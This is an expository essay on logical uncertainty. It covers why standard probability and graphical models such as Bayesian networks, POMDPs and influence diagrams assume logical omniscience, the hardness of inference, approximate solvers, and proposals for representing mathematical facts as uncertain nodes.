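# Logical uncertainty and the limits of Bayesian networks, POMDPs and influence diagrams

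## Uncertainty about what one's own information already implies

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as the output of a known program or the truth of a mathematical statement. Thinking alone could remove it, whereas only observation can remove empirical uncertainty, which is about the state of the world. Probability theory gives a well-developed account of empirical uncertainty, but its textbook form does not allow for logical uncertainty. Statisticians, logicians and computer scientists have been trying to fix this since at least 1950.

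*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty using a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer may know exactly which algorithm the computer runs and still be unable to predict its output. An unseen coin toss may have set the input, in which case the observer has to learn how the coin fell by looking, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising beliefs. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, which the observer has not worked out. There is then nothing further to observe, because the answer follows from the code and the definition of π, which the observer already has.

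Most practical problems mix the two. An engineer may be unsure what load a bridge will carry, and also unsure what the equations imply for a given load. Pure mathematics provides the clearest examples of uncertainty about implications alone. Mathematicians long considered the Riemann hypothesis likely, on a good deal of evidence but without a proof, and their uncertainty did not come from missing observations of the physical world. They had a credence in it, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the general problem as attaching "something like probabilities" to claims that an agent has not yet proved or refuted. The qualifier "something like" is needed because numbers that obey all the laws of probability cannot represent this kind of uncertainty.

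### Three standard models

Computer scientists commonly represent uncertain reasoning and decision with Bayesian networks, influence diagrams and POMDPs, all of which rest on ordinary probability.

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph (arrows, with no loops) whose nodes are variables. Its joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given its parents, the nodes with arrows into it:

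$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}(x_i))$$

If rain wets the road and a wet road delays the bus, then P(rain, wet, late) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) × P(late | wet). This factorisation is equivalent to the Markov condition, that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Someone who knows that the road is wet learns nothing more about whether the bus will be late from hearing that it rained.

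An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and for utility. Arrows into a decision node mark what the decision-maker knows when choosing. To solve the diagram is to find the policy δ, a rule from what is known to what to do, with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(\delta)=\sum_{x}P_\delta(x)\,U(x)$$

Here x runs over all joint values of the variables, including decisions, and P_δ is the distribution that results when the decisions follow δ. Suppose rain is 60% likely given the forecast, getting soaked lowers utility by 10 units, and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 2. Leaving the umbrella at home lowers utility by 6 on average, so the best policy after that forecast is to take it.

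A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models acting over time when the agent sees the state only through noisy observations. R-universe, a repository of statistical software, traces the framework to Karl Johan Åström's work of 1965 and defines it as a 7-tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a, and R(s, a) is the reward. Ω is the set of possible observations, O(o | s′, a) the probability of observing o on arriving in s′, and γ a discount on later rewards. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought these methods from operations research into artificial intelligence. The agent never sees s. It carries a distribution b over the states and revises it after each action and observation:

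$$b'(s')\propto O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The standard example, also used in the manual for the *pomdp* software package, puts a tiger behind one of two closed doors with equal probability. In Bielefeld University's *POMDP Tutorial*, an agent that listens while the tiger is on the left hears "left" with probability 0.85. If listening is equally accurate when the tiger is on the right, one report of "left" raises the agent's credence that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

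The formalisms are closely related. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes*, for instance, uses Bayesian networks to write POMDPs compactly. All the formalisms have an obvious way to represent uncertainty about the unseen coin behind the input wire. The input becomes a variable X, the output becomes a variable Y, and the table for Y given X puts probability 1 on whatever the program returns. They have no such obvious way to represent the uncertainty left by the unfinished calculation about π, because filling in the table correctly requires already knowing what the program returns. This problem is separate from any difficulty in drawing inferences from the table afterwards.

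### Logical omniscience

The assumption here is logical omniscience, which means that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on the logic of knowledge with first identifying it. In standard logics of knowledge, if φ implies ψ and an agent knows φ, then the agent also knows ψ. An agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic therefore knows every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs would fill a library.

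The same assumption enters probability through coherence. Credences are coherent when they obey the probability laws, including probability 1 for every theorem. So if A implies B, coherence requires that P(A) ≤ P(B). B can hold either with A or without it, so P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B and not A). Since A implies B, P(A and B) = P(A), and therefore P(B) cannot be less than P(A).

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Let φ be that claim, and suppose it is true.

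1. A long enough calculation proves φ, and a provable statement follows from anything whatever. So 1+1=2 implies φ.
2. By the inequality above, P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ).
3. The left-hand side is 1, because 1+1=2 is a theorem. So P(φ) = 1.

If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives P(φ) = 0. A coherent reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of a true claim about a remote digit as it is of 1+1=2 or any other theorem, whether or not anyone has done the calculation.

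Some frameworks have an even stronger requirement. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, as described in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026), assigns probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. The distinction between provable and unprovable truths doesn't matter for digits of π, because a finite calculation settles each of them. Mercier and colleagues also reconstruct the motive, which is reasonable. They explain that the interesting credences concern empirical matters, and the arithmetic stays in the background to help express them. That defence works well when the calculations take little computation, but it doesn't help the observer at the output wire, whose uncertainty is entirely about the arithmetic.

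### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that would satisfy the assumption. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows exactly which button presses would produce which pixels, so all his uncertainty is empirical. Demski and Garrabrant call such an agent "dualistic". It is also called Cartesian, meaning that it is modelled as separate from its environment, with fixed input and output channels. As a formal counterpart they offer AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable environment and is itself uncomputable. A POMDP has a similar structure, since A and Ω are the fixed channels and the belief b is outside the set of states it is about.

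Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's other character, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to affect, and is smaller than that world. They add that such agents lack well-defined input and output channels, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as their surroundings. Emmy's size matters most here. She might know the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions, and so be certain which universe she is in, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. She would then have no empirical uncertainty, yet she could hardly predict anything.

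Agents that are not embedded in their environment can also have this problem. A chess player is as cleanly separated from the board as Alexei is from his game, and knows all the rules, but still cannot tell whether a position is won. An agent only has to be small relative to the problem it faces. Embedding rules out the reply that one could always imagine a bigger computer, because Emmy's computer has to fit inside the world it models. It also means that her own future decisions are among the facts she has to predict.

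### From Good to Hacking

The difficulty is much older than Emmy. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, considered the proposition that the millionth figure of π is a 7. He thought it natural, at least for betting, to give this a probability of about 1/10, but conceded that under his theory, as under most others, the probability had to be 0 or 1. He suggested weakening the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, so that it applies only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, listed the decimal expansion of π among the things a person might be uncertain about, alongside such things as whether an egg is rotten, but admitted that the example was "a little anomalous". He added in a footnote that a logical person "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions".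 By 1967 Savage was treating this as a defect of the theory, because someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. (The quantity such a person should consider is now called the value of computation, which is the expected gain in decision quality from running a computation before acting, minus its cost.) Hacking, replying the same year, argued that the problem was entirely general and concerned logical consequence as much as remote digits. Like Good, he proposed weakening coherence, so that an implication constrains a person's credences only once the person has established it.

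### Three tests

Good's amended axiom makes room for the answer 1/10. Whether it supports that answer is another matter, and the same gap opens in many later proposals. It helps to put three tests to any formalism that offers to represent logical uncertainty:

1. Can it hold a credence strictly between 0 and 1 about a logical fact?
2. Does it determine what that credence should be?
3. Does it determine how thinking should change that credence?

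Coherent probability cannot represent this kind of uncertainty, by the derivation above, and neither can plain proof search. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. FairBot either finds the proof within its allotted budget or does not, and it has no way to represent that a proof looks likely.

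Relaxing a law of probability makes room for intermediate credences but does not settle which ones to hold. Good's axiom allows a credence of 1/10 that the millionth digit is a 7, but it also allows 9/10, with the other nine digits sharing the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues object that suspending P(A) ≤ P(B) until somebody proves that A implies B leaves open what the credences should be in the meantime. Requiring credences to become coherent eventually is not enough either. They imagine a reasoner who is 100% sure that a program will output 0 on a certain input, and also 100% sure that it will output 1, until the program finishes and the reasoner corrects both credences. This reasoner is coherent in the limit, but its credences are useless until then. Justifying the figure of 1/10 requires a further principle, such as that a credence should match the rate at which similar claims turn out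 true when nothing better is available. Garrabrant and colleagues propose the logical inductor, a sequence of credences over sentences that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit.

A formalism that assigns probability 1/10 to the digit may still give no guidance on what to believe halfway through a calculation, or after the proof of a related theorem. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Such a formalism may not determine how large the increase should be. Demski and Garrabrant report a problem with the natural approach, which is to treat the new theorem as evidence and apply Bayes' theorem. If the reasoner starts with a computable prior over mathematics in general, its credences swing wildly instead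 of settling down as it conditions on more and more proved statements. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that even the first update is difficult, because it requires knowing how probable each hypothesis made the evidence, and a reasoner who has not worked out what a hypothesis implies does not know that probability.

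## What Bayesian networks, POMDPs and influence diagrams assume about computation

The definition of a graphical model determines the right answer to any calculation made from it, but does not include the work of finding that answer. An agent that behaves exactly as the model prescribes therefore has every answer immediately, without any computation.

### Where the computing happens

Inference in a Bayesian network means finding the probability of a query Q given evidence E, using P(Q | E) = P(Q, E) / P(E). The numerator and denominator are each a sum of products of entries in the network's conditional probability tables. With n unobserved binary variables, the plain sum can have 2ⁿ terms. No node in the network represents whether the sum has been computed.

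Cozman and Mauá (2016), in *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages*, separate the chance in a network from the calculation by rewriting any network over binary variables as independent random roots plus nodes defined by logical formulas. In one of their examples, Y is true with probability 1/3, and X is true with probability 7/10 if Y is true and 1/5 if Y is false. The rewritten network adds two independent coins, Z₁ with probability 7/10 and Z₀ with probability 1/5, and defines X as "(Y and Z₁) or (not Y and Z₀)". Only Y, Z₁ and Z₀ are now random, and their values determine X. Therefore P(X) = 1/3 × 7/10 + 2/3 × 1/5 = 11/30. Someone who has written down the three probabilities but not done this sum is uncertain about the value of P(X) in the same way that the observer at the output wire is uncertain about a digit of π.

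In a POMDP some of the work is in the belief update, b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s). The sum runs over every old state s, and the agent needs one such sum for every new state s′, so in general the number of multiplications is proportional to the square of the number of states. If 30 binary features describe the state, there are about a billion states and about 10¹⁸ products. The model's clock advances once for each action and observation, and it stands still during the update. The agent in the tiger problem can listen at the door, but it has no action for thinking. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller note that computing or even storing a full belief is intractable in large problems, and they work with approximate beliefs instead. The agent must also choose an action. The value of a belief satisfies

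$$V(b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where P(o | b, a) is the probability of observing o and b_{a,o} is the updated belief. The optimal agent acts on V, and nothing in the 7-tuple represents the effort of finding it. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, start from a complete model of the environment and still found the existing algorithms highly inefficient.

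Solving an influence diagram requires maximisation as well as inference. A decision with two options and five binary observations has 2³² possible policies, or more than four billion. A solver can avoid listing them by choosing separately for each of the 32 patterns of observations, but each choice still requires inference to compute expected utilities. Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* shows that algorithms for Bayesian networks can solve the whole problem. One way is to rescale utility to run from 0 to 1, treat it as the probability that an extra binary node is true, and choose the decision that makes this probability highest. In the umbrella problem, getting soaked becomes 0, staying dry without an umbrella becomes 1, and carrying the umbrella becomes 0.8. Given a 60% chance of rain, the extra node has probability 0.4 if the decision is to leave the umbrella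 and 0.8 if it is to take it, so taking it is the better decision.

### Why computing is worth nothing to an omniscient agent

Let a node C be the output of a program f run on an input K, like the output wire's variable Y. Once the agent knows that K = k, C equals f(k) with probability 1. C's probability table doesn't include f's running time, so a program that would take a century has the same kind of table as one that adds two digits.

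It follows that no computation is worth its cost to such an agent. Let e be everything the agent knows, and let C = f(e) be the output of a computation that it could run before acting. The value of the computation is the expected utility of acting after seeing C, minus the expected utility of acting now, minus the cost:

$$\mathrm{VOC}=\sum_c P(C=c\mid e)\,\max_a E[U\mid a,e,C=c]\;-\;\max_a E[U\mid a,e]\;-\;\text{cost}$$

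1. Since e determines C, P(C = f(e) | e) = 1. Only the term with c = f(e) remains in the sum.
2. Conditioning on an event of probability 1 leaves expectations unchanged, so E[U | a, e, C = f(e)] = E[U | a, e] for every action a.
3. The first two terms therefore cancel, and the value of the computation is minus its cost.

Randomising a computation does not make its output more informative about utility. If a program also uses random draws, its output is a function of e and those draws. When the draws are independent of everything relevant to utility, conditioning on them leaves E[U | a, e] unchanged.

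In these models, observing the world can have value even though calculating cannot. In the umbrella problem, learning for certain whether it will rain raises expected utility from −2 to −1.2, because the agent then carries the umbrella only on the 60% of occasions when it needs it. Calculations can have value in the same way if the agent is allowed to be unsure of their results. Consider a bet that wins 10 if a remote digit of π is even and loses 8 if it is odd. A person with a credence of 1/2 that the digit is even would accept, for an expected gain of 1. If they could calculate the digit first, they would win 10 half the time and decline otherwise, for an expected gain of 5. The calculation is therefore worth 4, minus any utility lost in doing it. It is worth nothing to a coherent agent, which already knows the digit, and this theorem formalizes a complaint Savage made in 1967. Research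 on metareasoning treats a computation as an observation that uses resources, so it has to give up the premise that the agent already knows the output.

### Three fair bits

A practical solver often cannot afford the exact answer, and it returns a different number. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be independent fair bits, and let φ be the formula

$$(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3)$$

The network for φ has three root nodes, a node for each clause, and a node for the conjunction. If x₁ is true, the first clause holds and the second depends on x₃. If x₁ is false, the second clause holds and the first depends on x₂. In both cases φ is true half the time, so P(φ) = 1/2.

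The two clauses are not independent, because they share x₁. The first fails only when x₁ is false and the second only when x₁ is true, so they can never fail together. Each clause fails for one of the four settings of its two bits, so each is true with probability 3/4. A solver might treat the clauses as independent to save time and multiply these probabilities to get 9/16. This is too high by 1/16, which is the probability the shortcut wrongly assigns to both clauses failing.

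The 1/2 expresses empirical uncertainty about how three coins fell. The 9/16 is not the probability of any event in this network, because every event's probability is a multiple of 1/8. It is the exact probability in a different network with four bits, where the second clause has its own copy of x₁. For the original network, 9/16 is an estimate of a quantity that the tables already determine.

An agent that used 9/16 as its credence in φ would be incoherent, and a bookmaker could profit from it. Four of the eight settings of the bits make φ true. If the agent correctly prices a bet on each setting at 1/8, the bookmaker can sell it a bet on φ for 9/16 and buy from it bets on those four settings for 4/8 in total. The payoffs cancel, and the agent loses 1/16 however the coins fell. The shortcut can also give different answers for equivalent formulas. The clause (x₂ or x₃) follows from the other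 two, so adding it to φ produces an equivalent formula, but the shortcut then gives (3/4)³ = 27/64, or about 0.42. Good's weakened axiom permits this kind of discrepancy for a person who has not yet seen that the two formulas are equivalent.

More charitably, the shortcut's answer can be read as an expected value for P(φ). Someone who has not worked out P(φ) might think it equally likely to be 4/8 or 5/8, which gives an expected value of 9/16. That person does have credences about a logical fact, the exact value of P(φ). But the shortcut supplies only the average, and someone wholly confident that P(φ) is near 9/16 would report the same average as someone with hardly any idea. How confident they are matters when deciding whether to check the answer.

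### How hard the omitted work is

The omitted calculations matter mainly because they are not always easy. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces the main negative results to the 1990s, beginning with Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a fast method can check when given a suitable certificate. A method is "fast" in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

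Cooper's proof turns the logical puzzle 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of a formula's variables makes all its clauses true, where each clause has three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). aimacode's *Investigate the complexity of exact inference* outlines the construction, which generalises the three-bit network.

1. Make each of the n variables a root node that is true with probability 1/2.
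2. Add a node for each clause, with the clause's three variables as parents and a table of zeros and ones.
3. Combine the clauses in a chain, so that each link is true if the previous link and the next clause are both true. A single conjunction node with m parents would need a table with 2ᵐ rows, and the chain avoids this.

The last link is true exactly when the whole formula is. The University of Washington's *Bayesian Networks Inference* gives its probability as the number of satisfying settings divided by 2ⁿ. The formula is therefore satisfiable if and only if this probability is above zero, so a fast inference algorithm would solve 3-SAT quickly. Multiplying the probability by 2ⁿ also gives the number of solutions. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) states that exact inference is thus hard for #P, the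 class of problems of counting solutions. Cozman and Mauá classify deciding whether P(Q | E) exceeds a given threshold as PP-complete. A typical problem in PP is deciding whether most settings of the variables satisfy a formula.

Valtorta and Loveland (1992), in *On the Complexity of Belief Network Synthesis and Refinement*, stress that Cooper's result holds even when all the local probabilities are correct. They add that filling in the tables can itself be intractable, because choosing parameters that reproduce a set of test cases is NP-hard, even for very simple trees and even when an expert supplies good approximate values to start from.

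Approximate inference is also NP-hard in general, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 for both of the usual kinds of approximation. If p is the exact conditional probability, an absolute approximation lies between p − ε and p + ε, and a relative one lies between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). The relative case follows from Cooper's construction, because a relative approximation is zero exactly when p is zero and so can be used to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

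How hard it is to estimate a probability to within an absolute error depends on whether there is evidence. Without evidence, a solver can simulate the network from the roots down, and 10,000 runs of the three-bit example estimate P(φ) with a standard error of 0.005. With evidence, artint.info's *Probabilistic Inference* states that even an error just below 0.5 is NP-hard to guarantee. A solver with that guarantee could solve 3-SAT by conditioning on the formula being true and estimating the probability that x₁ is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the exact probability is above zero, so some solution has x₁ true. If the estimate is below 0.5, some solution has x₁ false. The solver could then fix x₁ accordingly and continue with x₂, and after n estimates it would have a solution if there is one.

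Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, found that counting is hard even where deduction is easy. If every clause has at most two literals, as in the three-bit formula, an algorithm can decide satisfiability in linear time. Counting the satisfying settings of such formulas is intractable, and even approximating the count is intractable for most of the restricted classes that Roth studied. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, argue that approximating the count within a multiplicative factor, with a small chance of failure, is still easier than counting exactly for a solver that can query an NP oracle.

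These are worst-case results, and many real networks are tractable. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) credits Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter with showing in 1988 that the cost of exact inference depends on treewidth, which measures roughly how far a graph is from being a tree. When treewidth and the number of values per variable are small, exact inference is fast even in big networks. The hardness result in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) applies to networks that allow conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins explains the paper's positive result, which depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest conditional probability of each value of each variable, across all settings of the variable's parents. If the largest such ratio grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network, a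 randomised algorithm gives a relative approximation in polynomial time. A node that represents a computation breaks this condition because its table contains zeros, so the nodes a modeller would use for logical facts can make inference hard.

Planning is harder still. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding an optimal policy takes polynomial time when the agent sees the state, but is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon when it sees the state only partially. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. They also concluded that most likely no controller with polynomial time and memory can carry out an optimal policy in general, even after unlimited precomputation. For infinite horizons, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon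 proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. Discounting later rewards does not remove this problem, but it lets a planner approximate the best achievable value by ignoring the distant future.

### Messages that look like credences

Some approximate solvers produce numbers that resemble degrees of belief much more closely than 9/16 does. Belief propagation is the best-known example. Draw a graph that links each clause to the variables in it, and let f_a be 1 if a setting satisfies clause a and 0 if it does not. Clauses and variables then exchange messages, each a small table of weights for the values of one variable:

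$$m_{a\to i}(x_i)\propto\sum_{x_j:\,j\neq i}f_a(x)\prod_{j\neq i}m_{j\to a}(x_j),\qquad m_{i\to a}(x_i)\propto\prod_{b\neq a}m_{b\to i}(x_i)$$

The left-hand formula weights each value of a variable by how easily the other variables in a clause can satisfy that clause. The right-hand formula combines the messages a variable has received from the other clauses. The estimated probability for a variable is the normalised product of all its incoming messages.

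The three-bit graph is a chain that runs from x₂ through the first clause to x₁, then through the second clause to x₃. The method is exact on graphs without loops, such as this one. The first clause weights x₁ two to one towards true, and the second weights it two to one towards false, so the method gives x₁ a probability of 1/2 of being true. It gives x₂ a probability of 3/4. Both are the exact probabilities given φ. The method avoids the mistake behind 9/16 because each clause sends a weight for each value of x₁, whereas the shortcut kept only one number per clause.

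Loopy belief propagation applies the same rules to a graph with loops, repeating them until the messages stop changing, which does not always happen. Adding the redundant clause (x₂ or x₃) creates a loop. The exact probability of x₂ is still 3/4, but the messages now settle at about 0.79 because the algorithm counts the redundant clause as further support. With just the two clauses (x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂), x₁ must be true whatever x₂ is. Starting from even weights, loopy belief propagation still settles at about 0.85 for x₁, and further rounds do not bring it closer to 1.

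Such cases are common in satisfiability problems. *Revisiting Algebra and Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2014) uses formulas with at most one solution to prove that inference remains hard when other operations replace addition and multiplication. If a formula has exactly one solution, each variable's exact probability given the formula is 0 or 1, so any estimate between 0 and 1 comes from an unfinished or faulty calculation.

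The physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation in 2002 for large random formulas. With three literals per clause, such formulas stop being satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Just below that ratio the solutions fall into many separate clusters, and within a cluster some variables keep the same value throughout. A clause issues a warning to a variable when its other variables are all stuck at values that violate it, so that only this variable can satisfy it. The message in survey propagation is an estimate of how often, across clusters, the clause issues that warning:

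$$\eta_{a\to i}=\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_{j\to a}$$

Here π_{j→a} is the estimated probability that the other clauses force variable j to the value that violates clause a. Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the events are independent, which was also the assumption behind 9/16. Once the messages stop changing, the solver fixes the variable with the strongest bias towards one value to that value, simplifies the formula and starts again. When little bias remains, it runs an ordinary search procedure on the remaining formula. The method found solutions to very large formulas close to the threshold, where earlier local search methods performed poorly.

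### Logical uncertainty or solver error

One could argue that graphical models already represent logical uncertainty, in their solvers' messages if not in their tables. The numbers in these messages concern facts that follow from the input, change as the computation proceeds, and guide what the solver does next. Like credences, they can be more or less accurate. A researcher could run loopy belief propagation on many formulas with one solution each, collect the variables that received about 0.85, and count how many are true. If about 85% were, it would seem pedantic to deny that the solver had sensible credences about them. Cozman and Mauá's construction also supports this reading, since it treats everything in a network except the independent coins as logic.

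The objection is that these numbers come from the algorithm, not the model. Given the two clauses, the network assigns x₁ a probability of 1, which a two-line argument by cases proves, but loopy belief propagation returns 0.85. Nothing in the network justifies believing 0.85 at any stage. On the three tests, a message can hold an intermediate value, and the algorithm determines both that value and how it changes from round to round. But producing a number by a rule is not enough reason to believe it, and here the rule stops at the wrong answer. Dagum and Luby's theorem also rules out a general guarantee of accuracy, because no fast algorithm can keep its errors below one half on every network with evidence unless P = NP.

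This problem matters in practice when a decision depends on the probability. Suppose a ticket costs 0.53 and pays 1 if the three-bit formula is true. At a probability of 9/16, the ticket looks worth buying, with an expected gain of about 0.03. At the exact value of 1/2, it has an expected loss of 0.03. A minute with a truth table would prevent the mistake, but by the proof above, an influence diagram that contains the formula assigns that minute zero value. The diagram has no variable for the solver's output and no probability that the output is wrong, so it cannot be used to decide whether to keep calculating.

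When the original network is the only model, 9/16 and 0.85 are therefore better described as solver error. They may still be good evidence about the exact answer, as survey propagation's success suggests. To use them as evidence, a modeller needs another network with separate variables for the exact answer and the solver's output, and a probability table that records how often the two agree.

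## Adding mathematical facts to a network as variables

Such a network needs a node for a mathematical fact, with a probability table that leaves the fact uncertain. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a separate reason to include such nodes. Without them, a network can make wrong predictions about physical events.

### Two calculators

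In Yudkowsky's example, one calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result, too close together in time for a signal to travel between them. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and trusts them, but has not done the multiplication. A reliable source tells the observer that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and the observer gives each a credence of 1/2.

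A purely physical graph has a node F for the factory that made the calculators, C_M and C_N for the machines, and O_M and O_N for the numbers on their screens. Arrows run from F to each machine and from each machine to its screen. By the Markov condition, the screens are independent once the observer knows the state of the machines:

$$P(O_M,O_N\mid C_M,C_N)=P(O_M\mid C_M)\,P(O_N\mid C_N)$$

Both factors are 1/2 for either number, so each of the four pairs of readings has probability 1/4. That includes 669186 in Mongolia with 669168 on Neptune, a pair that anyone who trusts the machines would give a probability of about 0.

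Yudkowsky illustrates the error with bets. The observer might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669186, and $1 for a similar ticket that pays if the Neptune screen shows 669168. But they would not pay even 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both things happen, although it would be worth $25 according to the physical graph. They would pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if at least one of them happens, because one of them must. That ticket is worth only about $1.58 according to the physical graph, so an agent relying on the graph would turn down a certain profit.

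Graphs often leave out a common cause, and the usual remedy is to add it. Yudkowsky compares the calculators to two people who each roll a die and add the number in a sealed envelope. Both envelopes hold the same number, so the sums are correlated, and adding a node for that number restores the Markov condition. Opening the envelopes would reveal the number, whereas the observer has already examined everything physical about the calculators.

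Yudkowsky therefore adds a node O_P for the product itself, with arrows to both screens. It is a latent node, meaning a variable that nobody observes directly. The joint probability becomes

$$P(O_M=a,\,O_N=b\mid C_M,C_N)=\sum_{v}P(O_P=v)\,P(O_M=a\mid v,C_M)\,P(O_N=b\mid v,C_N)$$

where v runs over the two candidate answers. If the machines are reliable, both screens show v, so each matching pair has probability 1/2 and each mismatched pair has probability 0. Seeing 669186 on one screen makes the observer certain of the product, and therefore of the other screen.

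Yudkowsky argues that a product can have a probability, which some statisticians would dispute because a product is a fixed number. He uses an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which a churning barrel holds 30 red balls and 10 white ones. The motions of the balls may already determine which one comes out next, but someone who cannot calculate those motions should still assign red a probability of 75%. Yudkowsky also says that the arrows from O_P represent the observer's ignorance, not arithmetic acting on the screens. This ignorance produces the same pattern of dependence as a physical common cause.

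### The latent node on the three tests

The node O_P can be given a credence strictly between 0 and 1, even though it represents a logical fact. The proof that such credences must be 0 or 1 does not apply, because O_P has no parents and the network therefore leaves out the arithmetic. The credences obey the laws of probability over the network's own variables, but they are not fully coherent, because 678 × 987 = 669186 is a theorem and its credence is only 1/2.

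The network does not determine what that credence should be, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. He offers the node as the obvious way to insert "a single computational uncertainty" into a Bayesian network, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the prior. The figure of 1/2 is easy to accept here only because a reliable source has reduced the possibilities to two.

The network partly explains how thinking should change the credence. It works well when the thinking ends in a physical event, such as a number on a screen or on paper, because that event can be another child of O_P. Yudkowsky gives an example in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, an online exchange with Gary Drescher. Two error-prone calculators show 17 and a third shows 18, so the answer is probably 17. If each calculator is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and 17 and 18 are the only candidates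 and equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives 17 a probability of 0.9.

Adding O_P to the network works less well for a calculation that is only partly done. The last digits of 678 and 987 are 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6. Of the two candidates, only 669186 does. Casting out nines, another quick check, compares digit sums, so it cannot separate the candidates, which contain the same digits. A network with only O_P cannot distinguish the check that helps from the one that doesn't. The modeller could add a node for the last digit, with a table linking it to O_P, but writing that table already requires most of the reasoning that the network is supposed to model.

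### Networks of many claims

Mathematicians have credences in many claims that bear on one another, so a separate prior for each is not enough. Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2006, connect claims by putting weights on logical formulas. Let a world x assign true or false to every atomic claim about a finite set of objects. Its probability is

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x')\Big)$$

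Here n_i(x) is the number of instances of formula i that are true in x, and w_i is the formula's weight. Each additional violated instance of formula i divides a world's probability by e^(w_i) if the counts for the other formulas stay the same.

Suppose the only formula is "A implies B", with weight w. Three of the four worlds satisfy it, so Z = 3eʷ + 1, and P(B | A) = eʷ/(eʷ + 1). If w = 2, this is about 0.88. As w grows, the probability that A is true and B is false approaches 0, and P(B | A) approaches 1.

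Richardson and Domingos showed that if the formulas are consistent and their weights are all equal and grow to infinity, the distribution becomes uniform over the worlds that satisfy every formula. Any claim that follows from the formulas then has probability 1, which is logical omniscience again. A modeller who is unsure whether an implication holds therefore has to give it a finite weight.

Once the modeller has chosen the claims and the weights, the formula determines every credence, but the results can be strange. Suppose A implies each of ten otherwise unrelated claims, and these implications, all with infinite weight, are the only constraints. A is then true in only one possible world, where all ten claims are also true, and false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 worlds, so its probability is 1/1,025. Many results would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians did not think it nearly impossible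 for that reason. Giving A its own weight of 10 ln 2 raises its probability to 1/2, but the modeller has then in effect chosen that probability.

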